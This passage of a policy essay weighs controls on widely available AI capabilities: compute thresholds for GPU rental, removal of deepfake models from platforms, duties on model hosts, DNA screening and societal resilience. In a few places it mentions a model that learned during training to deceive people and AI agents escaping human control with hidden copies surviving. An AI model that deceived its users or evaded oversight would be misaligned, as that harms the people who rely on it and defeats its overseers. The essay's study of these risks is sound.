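According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule defines a significant amount of computing as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is

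12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips.

Training DeepSeek-V3 on 760 H100s would have taken about five months instead of just under two, so the rule would have delayed such a model by about three months but not prevented it.

Companies could also try to rent from several data centres. The rule adds together the computing of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network, so running a single training run across several sites might count as linking them. Separate experiments at separate sites would be harder to count.

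The limit measures performance instead of counting chips, so faster chips don't weaken it. Better algorithms do. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, 760 H100s running for a year would perform about 8×10^24 operations. If a dangerous capability first takes 3×10^26 operations to train, and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a developer could train it within the limit after

ln(3×10^26 / 8×10^24) / ln a years.

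That is about 3.3 years if a is 3, and 1.6 years if a is 10. A lower limit would last longer but would force providers to investigate many more customers.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. His paper *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and regulating computing power would then be infeasible. To delay this, his proposed regime would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such restrictions would interfere with much ordinary science, and a government could have trouble proving to its rivals that it had no secret research programme.

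Limits on training also don't affect models that already exist. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A server with eight H200s can hold Kimi K2.5, so 760 of those chips could run 95 copies and a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500. Chip controls can therefore still limit how many copies someone runs at once, which matters in a large hacking campaign but much less when a person needs only one copy to help design a pathogen.

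Barnett suggests that governments discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would keep most chips in a few large data centres. Small companies could still use AI, but they would depend on a few suppliers and could no longer keep sensitive work on their own machines.

### Platforms that distribute or run models

Most people download open-weight models from a few websites, so a government could require those websites to remove dangerous models. Experience with models for making sexual deepfakes suggests that removal reduces casual access but rarely eliminates a model.

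*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes an organised effort to archive more than 5,000 models for making sexual images of people without their consent and re-upload them to Hugging Face. The models broke Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. *Monet* (2026) traced 3,820 archived files of harmful image models to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Most had no meaningful description, which made them harder for moderators to notice, and some developers disguised keywords to get past automatic filters.

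Only 424 accounts had uploaded those files, an average of nine each. A platform that investigated uploaders, instead of waiting for users to report models one at a time, could have removed thousands of files by closing a few hundred accounts. Uploaders could open new accounts, but they would have to keep doing so.

Platforms can also block known files by their digital fingerprints. This takes few resources and affects few innocent users, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a platform would also have to look for close copies. People can still share files directly between their own computers.

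*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card that would list which model a new one is based on, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. The card would help a hospital choose a model, but someone distributing a model for crime would lie on it or leave it blank.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control, because they see the requests. A law could require them to test each model for named dangers, screen requests about those subjects and investigate coordinated accounts. Cloud companies already offer some of the tools. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Google's safety filters in its taxonomy of controls on running models. The largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so for now there are few enough hosts to regulate. This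 control weakens as smaller models improve and people can run them at home. It also reduces privacy, particularly for businesses that chose open-weight models to keep their data away from AI developers.

I would expect duties on hosts to work best against people who want convenience, and worst against well-organised attackers.

### Rules on users

Rules on use apply no matter who made the model, so the spread of a capability weakens them less than it weakens any rule on developers. Hacking a bank is a crime whether the hacker uses Claude, GLM or no AI at all. But the police have to identify the hacker, who may live in a country that won't cooperate.

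Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can also burden far more people than a frontier law would. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking and other services. An employer that posted a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

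They also argue that users can't control some of the most serious risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a company that buys access to it has little chance of noticing and may be among the victims.

These are good reasons not to replace developer rules with use-based ones, but they are weaker objections to narrow duties on organisations whose failure would endanger the public. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can protect against the risks. A regulator could require power companies to limit which controls an AI system can operate, keep a manual alternative and practise using it. Many power companies already answer to a regulator, and these precautions would help against a faulty closed model as well as a hostile open one.

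Liability could reach both developers and users. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability when advanced models are misused. The threat of a lawsuit gives a large company a strong incentive to take care, but a start-up with $5 million cannot compensate victims for $1 billion in damage. Liability therefore becomes less effective as capabilities spread to smaller developers, unless the law requires insurance.

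### DNA suppliers and other physical barriers

A model can explain how to make a pathogen, but someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy them. There are far fewer suppliers than AI users, and the screening is the same whichever model helped write the order. Most legitimate customers never order a dangerous sequence, so the checks delay few of them.

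Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker will look for one that doesn't. Attackers could also divide an order among several suppliers or buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. Better biological models may also weaken screening by designing proteins that work like known toxins but have unfamiliar sequences. Suppliers would need to share information about suspicious orders, and to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles.

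*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) notes that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues that governments should build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) groups DNA screening and laboratory regulation with disease monitoring, tracing attacks to their source, and emergency preparation.

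A simple calculation shows why several layers help. Suppose an attacker has to obtain DNA, make a working pathogen and release it before anyone intervenes, and has a 20% chance of succeeding at each stage. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If a model doubles the chance at every stage, the total rises eightfold to 6.4%. But a government could bring it back to 0.8%, without knowing which model the attacker used, by improving DNA screening until only 5% of attackers got past it (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8%). The true benefit would be smaller because the stages are not really independent, as a skilled team is more likely to succeed at all of them.

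There are fewer barriers of this kind against hacking, but some critical systems can have them. An operator can fit a mechanical valve that prevents dangerous pressure whatever the software does, or keep a backup of its data offline. These measures lose effectiveness slowly as AI improves, because a better model still can't override a mechanical valve, but they cost money at every site.

### The case for resilience

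In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad range of defences, with safer models as only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. A resilient society can withstand misuse and recover from it, so it depends less on predicting which developer will create the next danger.

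Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human institutions. In the newer essay, they and Bommasani again expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe, or trying to preserve existing institutions that need reform.

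Resilience is more durable than any control on models, and many of its measures would be worth having anyway. But it requires action from a huge number of organisations. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe also affect defenders, such as hospitals that cannot adapt as fast as a criminal gang. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why institutions need reform, but reform is slow too.

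A more serious objection is that society cannot absorb some harms. Nobody can reverse the deaths in a pandemic the way a bank can refund fraud victims and improve its checks. Even a 1% chance of such an event each year adds up to about 26% over 30 years. Barnett also worries about models that could automate AI research and so produce even more dangerous successors. If someone published the weights of such a model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, and they could never verify that every copy was gone. Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

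That argument depends on how likely such models are. If governments acted on every imaginable catastrophe, they could impose heavy burdens for dangers that never appear. But chip tracking and capability reporting are much less burdensome than a ban on research, and they would also help people who mainly want better defences.

The two positions are also less opposed than they seem. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that widespread dangerous capabilities would amply justify massive investment in resilient infrastructure. They expect frontier models to be among the best defensive tools, so governments would still need to oversee the companies that build them. Resilience is a reasonable main strategy for limited, recoverable harms. For a pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, it should support earlier barriers, because recovery may come too late.

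### Controls left after a capability has spread

No study has compared all these controls directly, so the entries below are rough judgements. They cover the case where anyone can already download a model with the relevant capability.

| Hazard | Chip and cloud controls | Duties on platforms and hosts | Rules on users and deployers | Physical and technical defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of ordinary businesses | Limit the number of simultaneous attacks | Block malicious requests to hosted models | Punish attackers whom police can identify | Faster software fixes and offline backups |
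| Attacks on power, water or hospitals | Little help against one careful attack | Some help if the attacker rents a model | Security duties on operators | Manual controls and spare equipment |
| Engineered pathogens | Very little, since one server may be enough | Remove specialised tools and block dangerous requests | Laboratory licences and inspections | DNA screening, disease monitoring and respirators |
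| Sexual deepfakes | Almost none | Remove models and close uploaders' accounts | Criminal penalties | Few |
| Mass fraud | Limit the volume | Detect coordinated accounts | Duties on banks and telephone companies | Identity checks and delays on large payments |
| AI agents outside human control | Cut off rented computing | Suspend the accounts they use | Limits on what agents can access | Isolated networks, though hidden copies may survive |
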